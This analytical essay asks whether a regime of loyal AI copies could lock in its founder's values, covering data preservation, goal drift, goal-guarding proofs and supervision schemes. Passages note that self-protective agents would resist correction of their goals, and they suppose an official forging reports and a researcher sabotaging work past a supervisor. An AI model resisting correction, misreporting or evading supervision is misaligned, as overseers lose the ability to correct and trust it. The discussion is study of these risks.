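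If Garfinkel is right, a regime that kept inventing things would keep changing the conditions its values had suited. MacAskill replies that invention will eventually run out and that a dominant power has no rivals. The lack of rivals answers much of Garfinkel's argument, because he thinks technology changes values partly by affecting which societies emerge and survive, and a world with one regime offers little to select from. Garfinkel himself mentions that humanity might take control of its future by coordinating closely and then locking things in. His argument explains why nobody has managed this so far without showing that it is impossible.

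Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more optimistic about preventing drift. He thinks people who care about drift already have a reasonable idea of how to avoid it, provided alignment is solved. They can keep the minds whose values matter separate from the work of competing and dealing with the world. In the extreme version, a person stays in isolation or cold storage, develops at their own pace and takes control of their resources later. Christiano thinks the main obstacle is that most people do not care about preventing drift. A principal who wants lock-in cares a great deal, so this is a fairly good reply to Barnett for such a principal. But it depends on the AIs outside still handing over control when asked, after learning and dealing with the world for a very long time.

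Removing competition might also make drift worse. Garfinkel notes that random drift could matter more if selection weakened. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson's similar argument that cultures become maladaptive without enough variety and selection to keep up with changing conditions and with their own drift. A single world regime would have little variety and no neighbours to expose its mistakes. Its defenders would say that it can use the saved state to correct itself. Comparing current officials with the original might well reveal drift from the principal's values, but not whether those values still worked in a changed world.

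### Whether societies harden with age

MacAskill's book compares history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. He gives the example of China, where many schools of thought competed before the culture became more rigid, and he thinks the whole world is now at the earlier stage. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is and that he elsewhere describes modern culture as homogeneous. China's age of competing schools was also the Warring States period, and Schliesser thinks the absence of an empire helped different values to flourish. He faults MacAskill for neglecting the institutions that sustain this variety and for treating technology as the cause of lock-in. Writing, for example, helped old ideas to last but also led to a great many new ones.

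Schliesser also considers it utopian to suppose, as *AGI and Lock-in* does, that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set up a lasting institution. But agreement is only one route, and MacAskill's book suggests that conquest may be the most likely one. His later essay describes how a single country could gain overwhelming power. Schliesser's complaint about measurement still stands, although the case for lock-in through loyal copies needs one institution to gain control and suppress variety, not societies in general to become more rigid as they age. Schliesser's example of writing is harder for MacAskill to answer, because AI might also generate new ideas faster than any regime could contain them, at least until one power controlled all AI.

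Hanson has since conceded part of the case. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a world government that adopts futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. He thinks such a government might prevent a collapse by tying itself to long-term goals that the collapse would defeat. He admits he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

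## Whether a stored mind can survive intact for millions of years

Hanson and the other sceptics mostly don't dispute the claim about storage, and Finnveden and colleagues count it among their safest premises. A stored mind is a long string of bits, and engineers know a lot about repairing strings of bits. But a regime that wanted to consult its founder after a million years would also need at least one copy to survive every disaster in that time, and a machine that could still run it.

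### Repairing damaged bits

Stored bits occasionally flip, for instance when a cosmic ray hits a memory chip. The simplest protection is to store each bit three times and use the majority value. If each copy independently has a small chance p of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 3p², because at least two copies have to be wrong. If p is one in a thousand, that is three in a million. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 10p³, or one in 100 million.

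The operator also has to correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Otherwise errors accumulate, and eventually most copies hold the wrong value.

Repetition takes up a lot of space. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that much less is enough. His noisy-channel theorem is about messages sent over a line that corrupts some of the bits, but storage is the same problem, with the message going to a later time instead of another place. If each bit flips with probability p, the capacity of the line is

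C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

C is the largest share of the stored bits that can carry the message itself. As long as the share stays below C, some code can make the chance of any error arbitrarily small if the message is long enough. If 1 percent of bits flip between repairs, C is about 0.92, so a very long message needs only about 9 percent more space. Plain repetition would need 23 copies of every bit to give a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits) a 99 percent chance of being recovered without error.

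In codes of this kind, each extra bit depends on many message bits. For example, it might show whether a group of them contains an odd number of 1s. A computer can work out which bits flipped by comparing many overlapping groups. Shannon proved that good codes exist without showing how to build them, but the best codes today come close to his limit, according to *AGI and Lock-in*.

### A petabyte for a billion years

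A reader asked Finnveden how much extra storage a petabyte of data would need to keep the chance of any error below 1 percent over a billion years (3.65 × 10¹¹ days). He based his answer on simple repetition, which means storing several copies of each bit. He used an error rate reported for computer working memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed that the operator resets all copies of each bit to their majority value once a day.

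| Copies of each bit | Chance per day that the majority goes wrong | Wrong bits expected in the petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about half of them |
| 3 | 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻²² | about 2 million |
| 5 | 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³² | about 0.0001 |

With one copy, a given bit has a 0.4 percent chance of never flipping, and by the end the data would be indistinguishable from random noise. With three copies, there are still about two million errors (Finnveden's rounded figure is a million). With five, there is a 99.99 percent chance that the whole petabyte has no errors.

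Five copies in one building would not survive an earthquake, so Finnveden puts five copies at each of five sites. He supposes that each site has a 0.1 percent chance per day of losing its data, roughly one loss every three years, and that the operator rebuilds it within a day. The data would be lost for good only if all five sites failed on the same day, which has a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ per day, or about 0.04 percent over a billion years. This takes 25 times the original storage, and he correctly calculates that the two risks together come to about 0.05 percent.

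The number of copies needed also doesn't depend much on the error rate. If bits flipped a thousand times more often than Finnveden assumed, five copies would leave about 100,000 errors, but seven would bring the chance of any error back down to about half a percent. Nobody knows how large a saved mind would be, but this hardly matters either, because a few more copies would make up for a larger size. How often the operator repairs the data matters more. With monthly repairs, the chance of an error with five copies would rise about 900-fold, to 9 percent.

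Finnveden argues that a regime needs the protection of a 25-fold increase only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. Applying it to all of a civilisation's data would be a heavy burden.

The scheme requires constant maintenance. Finnveden points out that error correction would not save a hard drive left alone for a billion years if the whole drive lost its magnetism. Someone has to supply power, notice failing hardware and build replacements, so the archive depends on a working civilisation. The storage premise therefore depends on the defence premise, because a regime that lost its factories would soon start losing its data.

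### Keeping a running mind free of errors

A mind is useful to the regime only when it runs, and a running mind performs enormous numbers of operations, any of which can go wrong. The circuits that take the votes can fail too. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) proposed guarding against such errors by carrying each signal on a bundle of parallel wires and doing each operation many times over. After each operation, a circuit he called the restoring organ shuffles the wires and combines them again, which pushes the bundle back towards agreement when some wires have started to carry different values. According to Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, if each part fails with a small probability ε and less than a fraction 5ε of the incoming wires are wrong, less than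 a fraction 2ε of the outgoing wires will be wrong.

The extra hardware grows very slowly with the length of the computation. Suppose that R-fold redundancy cuts the chance of failure in each step to about e^(−cR), where c depends on the quality of the parts. Over w steps, the total risk is at most w × e^(−cR). To keep this below some limit η, the operator needs

R = (1/c) × ln(w/η).

The redundancy grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, w, so squaring w roughly doubles the redundancy. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), von Neumann argued for this result, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made it rigorous.

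Von Neumann assumed parts that failed once in every 200 operations. A bundle of 1,000 wires then failed about 3 percent of the time, but one of 10,000 failed about once in 6 billion operations. If the parts had failed more often than about once in 93 operations, no bundle would have been large enough. He also estimated that a machine the size of the human brain would need about 28,000 wires per bundle to go 10,000 years between serious errors. Extrapolating from his table, going 10 billion years would take about 7,000 more wires per bundle.

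Repair can also work without central control. Gács describes a rule, discovered by the mathematician Andrei Toom, in which each cell in a grid holds one bit and repeatedly switches to the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. A patch of wrong cells shrinks steadily and disappears. Simulations suggest that the rule works even when random errors affect about 6 percent of cells at each step. An infinite grid would keep its stored bit forever, while a finite grid must eventually lose it, though the expected time before that happens grows exponentially with the grid's size.

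All these results assume that parts fail more or less independently. Von Neumann assumed that every part always had the same chance of failing, whatever had happened before, and he called this assumption "unrealistic".

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in every thousand chips in Google's data centres sometimes computes wrong answers without any sign of trouble. In tests, the typical faulty processor gave about one wrong output every 1,200 hours, far more often than radiation would cause, and the errors recurred on the same chips. Many faults are also hard to find in advance. For one type of server, testing before deployment caught only 12 percent of the defective machines.

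Finnveden thought errors in the voting itself would be negligible if the system were designed well. Suppose instead that one processor at a time does all the voting for the petabyte, and the operator draws each replacement from a stock like Google's. If faulty chips err at the typical rate, the voting will go wrong roughly seven million times in a billion years. Flipped bits, by comparison, have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing even one error. A better design would give each of the five copies its own processor, which reads the other four copies but can correct only its own. Three processors would then have to make the same mistake on the same bit before the error became permanent.

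Operators of large computations today mostly save their progress and restart after a failure. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 processors stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Saving and restarting takes up 12 to 43 percent of training time at large scale. A regime could run its digital officials this way and lose little. But restarting helps only with failures that someone notices. If a chip silently corrupts a mind, the next saved state will include the damage, so the regime would also have to keep older copies. Saving and restarting also does not prevent changes that come from correct processing, such as learning.

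### How many backups would last forever

If a lone copy has the same chance of destruction every year, it is certain to be lost eventually. A fixed number of backups only delays the loss, because there is always some chance that all of them will fail in the same year. Backups can make the loss less than certain only if their number keeps growing.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) describes an archive that adds one copy a year and rebuilds any it loses, so it starts year n with n copies. Even if each copy has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, the data have about a 29 percent chance of surviving forever. Most of the risk comes at the start, when there are only one or two copies.

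One new copy a year is far more than the archive needs. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, suppose that each copy has an independent chance μ of destruction in each period, and that the owner replaces lost copies from the survivors. With N(t) copies in period t, the chance of losing all of them in that period is μ^N(t), so the chance of surviving forever is

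P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

As long as there is always at least one copy, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of all the terms μ^N(t) is finite. Now let the number of copies grow as log_a(t), meaning that the owner adds a copy each time the age of the archive multiplies by a. Then

μ^(log_a t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ) / ln(a).

The sum of t^(−b) over all t is finite only if b is greater than 1, so a must be less than 1/μ. MacAskill gives the same condition for a regime's yearly risk of falling, which must shrink faster than 1/t.

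If each copy has a 10 percent chance of destruction per year, the limit for a is 10, and a = 5 is safely below it. Suppose the regime keeps 2 + log₅(t) copies in year t, so that it starts with two copies, one of them a spare. It would have about 11 copies after a million years and 15 after a billion. The risk of losing every copy in year t is 0.01 × t^(−1.43), which adds up to about 3 percent over all future years. About 70 percent of that risk falls in the first ten years, so the regime could easily reduce it by making more copies at the start. With six initial copies, the total risk would be about three in a million.

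### When one cause damages every copy

Backups protect against independent losses, so their value depends largely on how often several copies fail together. Sandberg and Armstrong show that moderate correlation is manageable. If half the copies are always lost together, for example because they are in the same city, the owner needs roughly twice as many copies to be equally safe.

Extra copies do not, however, reduce the risk of common-mode failure, where one cause destroys or alters every copy. If that risk is a constant one in a million per year, as in the earlier example, the archive has at most a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, whether the regime keeps ten copies or ten billion. Eubanks illustrates this point with a giant comet hitting the planet.

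This also limits how many copies are worth making. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of destruction per year, the chance of losing six independent copies in the same year is one in a million, equal to the common-mode risk in the example. A seventh copy would nearly halve the combined risk, but more copies after that would make almost no difference. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving a million years, the regime would need to reduce the common-mode risk to below about one in ten million a year.

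Storing copies far apart helps protect a mind from physical disasters. Copies on several planets would survive a comet strike, and copies around several stars would survive the death of the Sun. But a faulty instruction can reach every archive on the maintenance network. Suppose the regime sends all its archives an update to the program that compares and repairs copies, and a bug makes the program treat one damaged file as the correct version. Each archive would then overwrite its good copy with the damaged one.

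Sandberg and Armstrong recognise that the system for finding and replacing lost copies can fail in this way. They suggest having several independent systems, with a further system to replace any that break, and slowly increasing the number of systems too. They concede that outside causes would still eventually limit the scheme, and that design flaws might as well.

Eubanks notes that life on Earth has survived by making copies that differ from one another, so that few disasters kill them all. A regime of loyal copies needs its copies to be the same, but it can still protect them against shared failures by storing identical data in very different ways. It can use several kinds of hardware, repair programs written by separate teams, and some records that nobody can rewrite. A write-once record cannot repair itself, but bad updates cannot alter it. Deliberate attackers are a harder problem because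 they can look for a weakness that all the copies share.

### What happens in real archives

David Rosenthal, who worked on digital preservation for nearly two decades, has long argued that people are too confident about storage. In *Bit Preservation*, Rosenthal (2008) asks what it would take to keep a petabyte for a century with a 50 percent chance that every bit survives. He treats bits like radioactive atoms, with a half-life after which each bit has a 50 percent chance of having flipped. He calculates that this half-life would have to be 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

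He compares this with a test at CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose staff wrote about 97 petabytes to their storage systems and checked the data over six months. They found about 192 million corrupted bytes, and two-thirds of the damage was permanent. This implies a half-life of 200 million years at best, so the systems would have to be at least a billion times more reliable to pass Rosenthal's test.

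In theory, this is less of a problem for Finnveden than it seems. His starting error rate implies a half-life of about 130 million years, slightly shorter than CERN's. Three copies with daily voting would raise this to nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ years, more than three times what Rosenthal requires. Finnveden and Rosenthal agree fairly closely on how often single bits fail, but they disagree on whether the failures are independent. Rosenthal has the better evidence on this point. He reports that every study of real storage systems has found significant correlations between failures. Studies have also found bugs that could destroy data in all the storage software they examined.

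In a 41-month study of 1.5 million disks from the storage company NetApp, researchers found more than 400,000 cases of silent corruption. The storage systems had redundancy and regular checks, but they detected more than 30,000 of these cases only while rebuilding lost data, when the remaining copies most need to be correct.

Rosenthal's *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010) explains why copies are rarely independent. Archives tend to use identical systems because they are cheaper to buy and run, so one software bug can damage the same data in every copy. The paper also describes a weakness in how archives check files. They often compute a file's digest, a short number that changes if the file does, and compare it with one recorded earlier. But a faulty storage service could return the old digest without reading the file. A safer method is to send the service a random string and ask for the digest of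 the string and the file together, which it can compute only if it still has the file.

Decay of the storage medium is only one way to lose data. *Archival Storage* (2025), a talk by Rosenthal, cites research showing that most of the errors users see come from other parts of the system, not from the disks or tapes. Encryption adds another risk, because an archive that loses its key loses all its encrypted data at once, however many copies it has. Extra copies of the key reduce this risk but make theft more likely.

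Present practice falls well short of Finnveden's scheme. The Library of Congress keeps three copies of the material it wants to preserve, two on tape and one off-site in Amazon's cloud (Watts 2026, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture*).

Much of Rosenthal's pessimism is about money, though. Libraries have small budgets, and few people want to pay for data that nobody uses. A regime that controlled the world economy could afford to protect its founder's mind. In 2008, keeping a petabyte on disk at one American supercomputer centre cost about $1 million a year, so Finnveden's 25 copies would have cost about $26 million a year. By 2025, Amazon charged about $11,000 a year to hold a petabyte in its cheapest archive, though retrieving it cost nearly $50,000.

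Money would not solve the problem of testing. Rosenthal calculates that a buyer could test a system against his one-century standard by filling a thousand units with data and waiting a year. If the system only just met the standard, the buyer would see a handful of flipped bits, too few to be sure that it had passed. Makers therefore rely on models to estimate reliability. Sun Microsystems claimed that one of its storage systems would last an average of 2.4 million years before losing data, but its terms of sale disclaimed any liability for loss. Rosenthal points out that a product could have that average even if 30 percent of units lost data in their first year.

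Common-mode risk is even harder to measure. Digital computers that store their own programs have existed for only about 75 years. An archive that had gone that long without losing everything would be good evidence only against yearly risks above about 4 percent. The regime needs a risk hundreds of thousands of times lower, and would have to infer it from an understanding of everything that could go wrong. Such an analysis would leave out bugs that nobody has discovered, which is a reason to have less confidence in the storage premise than Finnveden's calculation suggests, at least over millions of years. The regime could lower the risk as it learned, but it would never have much direct evidence of how low it was.

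### Bits that survive but no longer run

Rosenthal has been checking his old backup discs for years and found that cheap DVDs nearly 18 years old still read perfectly. But he notes that the market for the discs and drives is dying. The data may well still be intact when no working drive is left to read them.

Archivists treat the loss of equipment that can read a storage medium as a separate problem from the medium's decay. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) describes how Natalie Nemes, a junior fellow at the Library of Congress, copies old floppy disks, CDs and USB drives before either problem makes them unreadable. She uses a custom-built machine for the floppies. The BBC's Domesday Project of 1986 recorded a portrait of Britain on LaserDiscs. Within about 15 years, hardly any working machine could read them, while the original Domesday Book of 1086 was still legible. Researchers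 recovered the contents of the discs by writing software that imitated the obsolete computer.

Archives deal with ageing equipment by copying everything to new equipment before the old kind disappears. Companies typically replace hard disks after five years, although the data on them could last 25. Watts calls the Library's version of this "perpetual migration". New materials might reduce the need for it. Microsoft's Project Silica writes data into glass that should last almost indefinitely without care, but it was still in the laboratory when Rosenthal discussed it in 2025. In his notes on the *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), he reports that two IBM researchers expect no viable alternative to tape, hard disks and flash memory within ten years. Flash cells also slowly leak charge, so someone has to rewrite them regularly.

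Copying the bits is the easier part, since a computer can check that the new copy is identical. A saved mind also needs the program that runs it, and that program needs the kind of machine it was written for. A regime could keep manufacturing the original machine forever. Or it could, like the Domesday researchers, write software that makes a new computer behave exactly like the old one. This is always possible in principle, because any general-purpose computer with enough memory can simulate any other, but the regime must have an exact description of the old machine. To test the result, it could store some inputs with the mind's original outputs and check that the new machine produces the same outputs, bit for bit. Hanson's worry about software rot applies less here than to working officials, because engineers would only have to rewrite the layer beneath the saved mind and would leave the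 mind itself unmodified.

This works as long as there are always engineers who understand the description, and after a collapse there might not be any. Microsoft stored a large collection of open-source software on film in an old coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic, so that it could survive an apocalypse. Rosenthal thinks nobody could use it after even a mild apocalypse, because survivors would have to reach northern Norway, cross nearly 600 miles of stormy sea, and still have working computers.

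The regime might be tempted to translate the mind into a new format that ran faster on modern hardware. The bits would then be different, so comparing them with the original could no longer show that the mind was unchanged. Even a small difference in how two chips round numbers can change what a neural network does. The regime would have to judge the translation by its behaviour, and a mind that passed every test might still answer an untested question differently from the original. A cautious regime would keep the original as a backup, even if it ran slowly on an emulator of its original hardware.

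## Whether a mind can keep learning and keep its values

A regime could lose its founder's values even with flawless storage, because its copies may change as they learn from ordinary work. Error correction preserves the stored bits and ensures that the computer runs the program correctly, but a program that learns changes its own data even when it runs correctly. Suppose a copy of Stalin governs a province for ten years and comes to pity the people there. His pity is not a hardware or storage error, so a majority vote among five backups of his current memory would preserve it.

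*AGI and Lock-in* lists the usual causes of change in human values: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Humans probably have these tendencies because they helped our ancestors, and designers who understood how training forms an AI's goals might be able to leave many of them out. A digital official need not get hungry or old, but it can't govern without new information.

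### Goals in a file and goals in a network

A chess program can keep its goal separate from what it learns. A few lines of code define checkmate, and the rest of the program works out how to reach it. The program can play a million games against itself and become far better at judging positions without changing the definition of checkmate. If engineers could build a loyal copy this way, they could protect its goal like any other file and let the rest of the mind learn freely.

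Human values, by contrast, seem to be a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Finnveden and colleagues allow that AGI may turn out the same way, and Hanson expects this of any large mind. In a neural network, the same weights can affect both what the mind knows and what it wants, so training that improves one may alter the other. For example, an official who reads forged petitions all day might get better at spotting forgeries but also become more suspicious of everyone. Such drift could be exceptionally rare, but it is hard to be confident of that in advance. Researchers have begun to test how well language-model agents keep their goals, but they can't run a test for centuries.

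A goal stored in a separate file has its own weakness, because the file has to describe the goal in terms of things the mind believes exist. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, so its goal may now refer to things that its new model of the world doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains.

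De Blanc works through a simple case in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and see whether it is at either end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. To translate the goal, de Blanc matches new squares to old ones so that each model predicts, as nearly as possible, what the other predicts. The best match pairs the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square counts as half the old second square and half the old third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

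Suppose its goal had been to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation would assign full value to the new second square and about half to the middle one, and we can't tell from the original goal whether half is right. The search also gave different answers depending on its random starting point, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. Two identical agents that each ran it once might end up with different goals. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

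A government would face the same problem with its own concepts. A principal's file might include the rule that every citizen gets one ration. If a citizen then makes a hundred copies of herself, the government can't tell from the rule whether to issue one ration or a hundred and one, even though the file is undamaged.

### Why a mind would guard its goals

A mind that saw its goals were about to change would usually have a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would destroy what it now values, so by its present standards the change would be a disaster. He expects such agents to write their goals down explicitly, even if their makers had buried them in a complicated algorithm, so that later versions know what to preserve. A loyal copy might therefore help the regime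 by recording its own scattered values explicitly, though any mistake in that record would be preserved too.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions. One, which he credits to Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show its enemy the change to deter it. A regime with no rivals would have little use for such a deterrent.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when goal-guarding holds. Their agent has a utility function u, which scores outcomes, and a policy π, which selects actions. Any action may also change the agent itself. The agent guards its goals if it values an action a at time t as

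Q_t(a) = E[u_t + γV_t(π_{t+1})].

Here E is the expected value, u_t is the score of the immediate result, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. V_t(π_{t+1}) is the value of everything that follows if the agent acts on the policy that action a leaves it with. The agent calculates both terms with its present utility function, so when it foresees how a change would affect its behaviour, it judges the result by the goals it has now.

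In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function to give every outcome the highest score. If it judges the future by whatever goals it will have then, it makes the change and stops trying to win. If it doesn't foresee how the change would affect its play, it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. An agent that foresees the effect and judges it by its current goals doesn't make the change, because a future self that scored every result equally would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent will change itself only in ways that are harmless by its original goals. Bill Hibbard's earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent would change itself only for a definite gain.

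This proof has limited use for a regime. It covers only changes that an agent chooses while knowing their effects, and the copy of Stalin who came to pity his province did not choose to. It also assumes a utility function that learning does not change, which a mind with scattered values lacks. The agent protects whatever goals it has, so if the principal found a mistake in his copies' goals, they would resist the correction. The proof also does not rule out an agent tampering with its information. For example, an official whose goal was to receive reports of full granaries might keep that goal forever and forge the reports.

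The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if each choice may fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. By step t, the future value that the agent has lost by modifying itself, as measured by its original goals, can be as large as

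min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The second term is everything the agent could have attained. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss starts at one ten-thousandth of that total and grows to all of it in about 920 steps. It grows because the agent discounts the future, so a distant disaster counts as a tiny loss today and a nearly optimal choice can include a change that leads to one. The closer γ is to 1, the more slowly the possible loss grows.

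These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent, but a regime that reset its copies would return t to 1 each time. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function can lose at most 2ε/(1−γ), however long it runs. This should reassure a principal who can give his copies only approximately the right goals.

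### Whether a mind can trust its successor

A regime that wanted better minds would have to build them, and the old minds would have to decide whether to trust the new ones. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that works the same way, it has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. It cannot do this if the successor uses the same proof system, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. A consistent proof system that can handle arithmetic cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. The AI could fully trust a successor that reasoned in a weaker system, but the next successor would have to be weaker again.

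There may be ways around this. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that the parent could prove that safety proofs will exist in future, without proving safety directly. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain agents would see no advantage in modifying themselves. In one proof, the agent settles its whole policy in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self's judgement. In another, the agent decides case by case, but the proof assumes that it believes its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". The theory is still far from showing how to build a trustworthy successor.

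Testing can replace proof, but if every upgrade carries the same small chance of introducing the wrong goals unnoticed, one will almost certainly do so eventually. The regime could avoid this problem by never upgrading, and Finnveden and colleagues think human-level minds are good enough for lock-in. But the regime can't avoid successors entirely, because a copy that has learned for ten years is also a kind of successor to the mind that started.

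Eubanks connects self-modification to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Eubanks imagines an intelligent machine with a "Rule Zero" against destroying itself. To survive in a changing world, the machine may have to rewrite its own rules. It would then need to check that neither future circumstances nor any rule it adopted along the way could lead it to drop Rule Zero. No method can check this for every machine. Rice's theorem extends this limit to almost any question about what programs will do, including whether they will always pursue a given goal.

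This rules out a test that works on every possible mind, but the regime only needs one that works on the minds it builds. Eubanks accepts that particular programs may be predictable, and quotes an engineer who was trying to build a checker that worked 99.9 percent of the time on programs written by humans. He is less convincing when he treats the chance that a randomly chosen program halts as something that lowers any intelligent system's chance of survival, since nobody would choose a government's minds at random. The theorems also concern programs that may run forever. If the regime deletes every copy after a year, testers could in principle learn everything a copy might do by trying every possible year of experience. There are far too many to try, so the practical limit for such a regime is the amount of testing required.

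### A court of restarted minds

Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual minds may drift and look for ways to keep the institution pursuing its goal anyway. If the goal is complicated, they would put a few central interpreters in charge of deciding what it means. Ordinary officials would need to intend what the interpreters intend and predict their rulings fairly well, but would not need to share all of the principal's values. A supervisor can check a prediction against the interpreters' actual ruling, but has no comparable way to check whether an official's values match the principal's. Officials would ask the interpreters about unfamiliar cases. Because a single interpreter could fail, the regime would have several and settle their disagreements before anyone acted on a ruling.

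The interpreters could be fresh copies of the saved original, who have had no time to drift. They could still go wrong while learning about the case, so for important decisions the regime would start many copies and brief each one with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the copies both discuss their conclusions and vote. It would be better to hold the vote first, because one persuasive copy could sway the others in discussion.

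Suppose that 11 judges vote, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of drifting far enough to rule wrongly. The court gets the case wrong only if at least six of them do, which has a probability of

P = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(11−k) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁶,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from 11. That is about six times in a million. With 21 judges, it would be about once in a billion. Mistakes would not build up in the judges themselves either, since the regime would delete them after each case.

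These judges are harder to make independent than memory chips because they are copies of one mind. If they all received the same briefing and ran without randomness, they would give the same answer, and 11 votes would be no more reliable than one. Different briefings help, but they don't remove the weaknesses the copies share. If one case in a thousand involved an argument that sways every copy that hears it, the court would go wrong at least that often, which is about 170 times the rate calculated above. Voting wouldn't prevent this common-mode failure, however many judges there were. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only against drift that is effectively random.

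### A judge from a thousand years ago

Suppose the regime saved Stalin's mind in 1953 and restarts it in 2953 to rule on a petition. Digital labourers now do all the work, and they have asked to count as workers, the class in whose name the state rules. Stalin has never heard of a digital mind, so before he can rule he has to learn what the labourers are, whether anyone can exploit them, what happened to the human workers, and that he is now software himself. Suppose this takes him six months of reading and interviews.

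He then rules for the labourers. He may have applied his old values to new facts, or six months among the labourers may have changed what he cares about. We can't tell which from the ruling alone, because a change in either his beliefs or his values could have produced it. Some cases are easier to judge. If he cancelled a canal after learning that it would flood Moscow, nobody would suspect that his values had drifted, since the Stalin of 1953 would presumably have done the same once he knew.

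Finnveden and colleagues think the answer depends partly on the goal, but they suggest some signs of drift. The clearest is a ruling that contradicts something the original said, in a way any sensible person would notice. This sign can't help us judge a ruling on digital labourers if Stalin never said anything about them.

The regime could also start another copy from 1953, give it a short and accurate summary of the ruling, and ask whether the judge had broken a rule that Stalin never wanted broken. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes using limited AI systems to search for summaries that would make the less-informed copy object. This might well catch a judge who had switched to the labourers' side, but it could also condemn a judge who was right for reasons that take six months to understand. A thorough search would probably find an accurate but shocking summary of almost any ruling, such as "You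 have put machines on a level with miners", which leaves out everything the judge learned.

Another sign of drift is that the result depends on something that should be irrelevant. Perhaps the copies who met the labourers before studying the economy ruled for them, and those who studied the economy first ruled against them. Some of the copies may have drifted, or Stalin's values may never have contained an answer, just as the goal of standing on the second square didn't settle what the middle square was worth. In that second case, somebody would have to make a choice that Stalin never made. Central interpreters could at least ensure that every official followed the same one.

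All the judges also depend on whoever briefs them. The officials who prepare the files in 2953 may have been running for centuries, and if they have drifted, they can mislead a perfectly loyal judge by choosing what he reads. Having some copies decide how to brief the others reduces this risk, but the first copies still have to learn about the world from someone. The regime could give them original records that no official can alter, but a thousand years of records would need a lot of sorting.

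The regime could use Shulman's method of saving a copy after it has learned, which would spare the next judge those six months but would also pass on any drift in values. The oldest saved state is the most faithful to Stalin, but it has the most to learn before it can judge anything.

### Supervision and loyalty tests

Judges could not do the regime's daily work. For a long job such as weapons research, Finnveden and colleagues propose making the smallest change to a trusted mind that would give it the necessary skill, then testing the result thoroughly. The minds doing the research would work on it for as long as they needed, while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. These supervisors could not judge every step, but the hope is that they could stop a catastrophic one.

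A supervisor who knows little about the work is less likely to be changed by whatever changed the researcher, but is also easier to fool. For example, a copy that knows no reactor physics can't tell whether a researcher is adding a safety valve or sabotaging the reactor. Tools for reading a mind's internal states might help, because they could show the supervisor that a researcher's goals had changed without exposing the supervisor to the argument that changed them. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, it is more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build minds transparent enough for this, if it chose its designs partly for that purpose and accepted the drawbacks.

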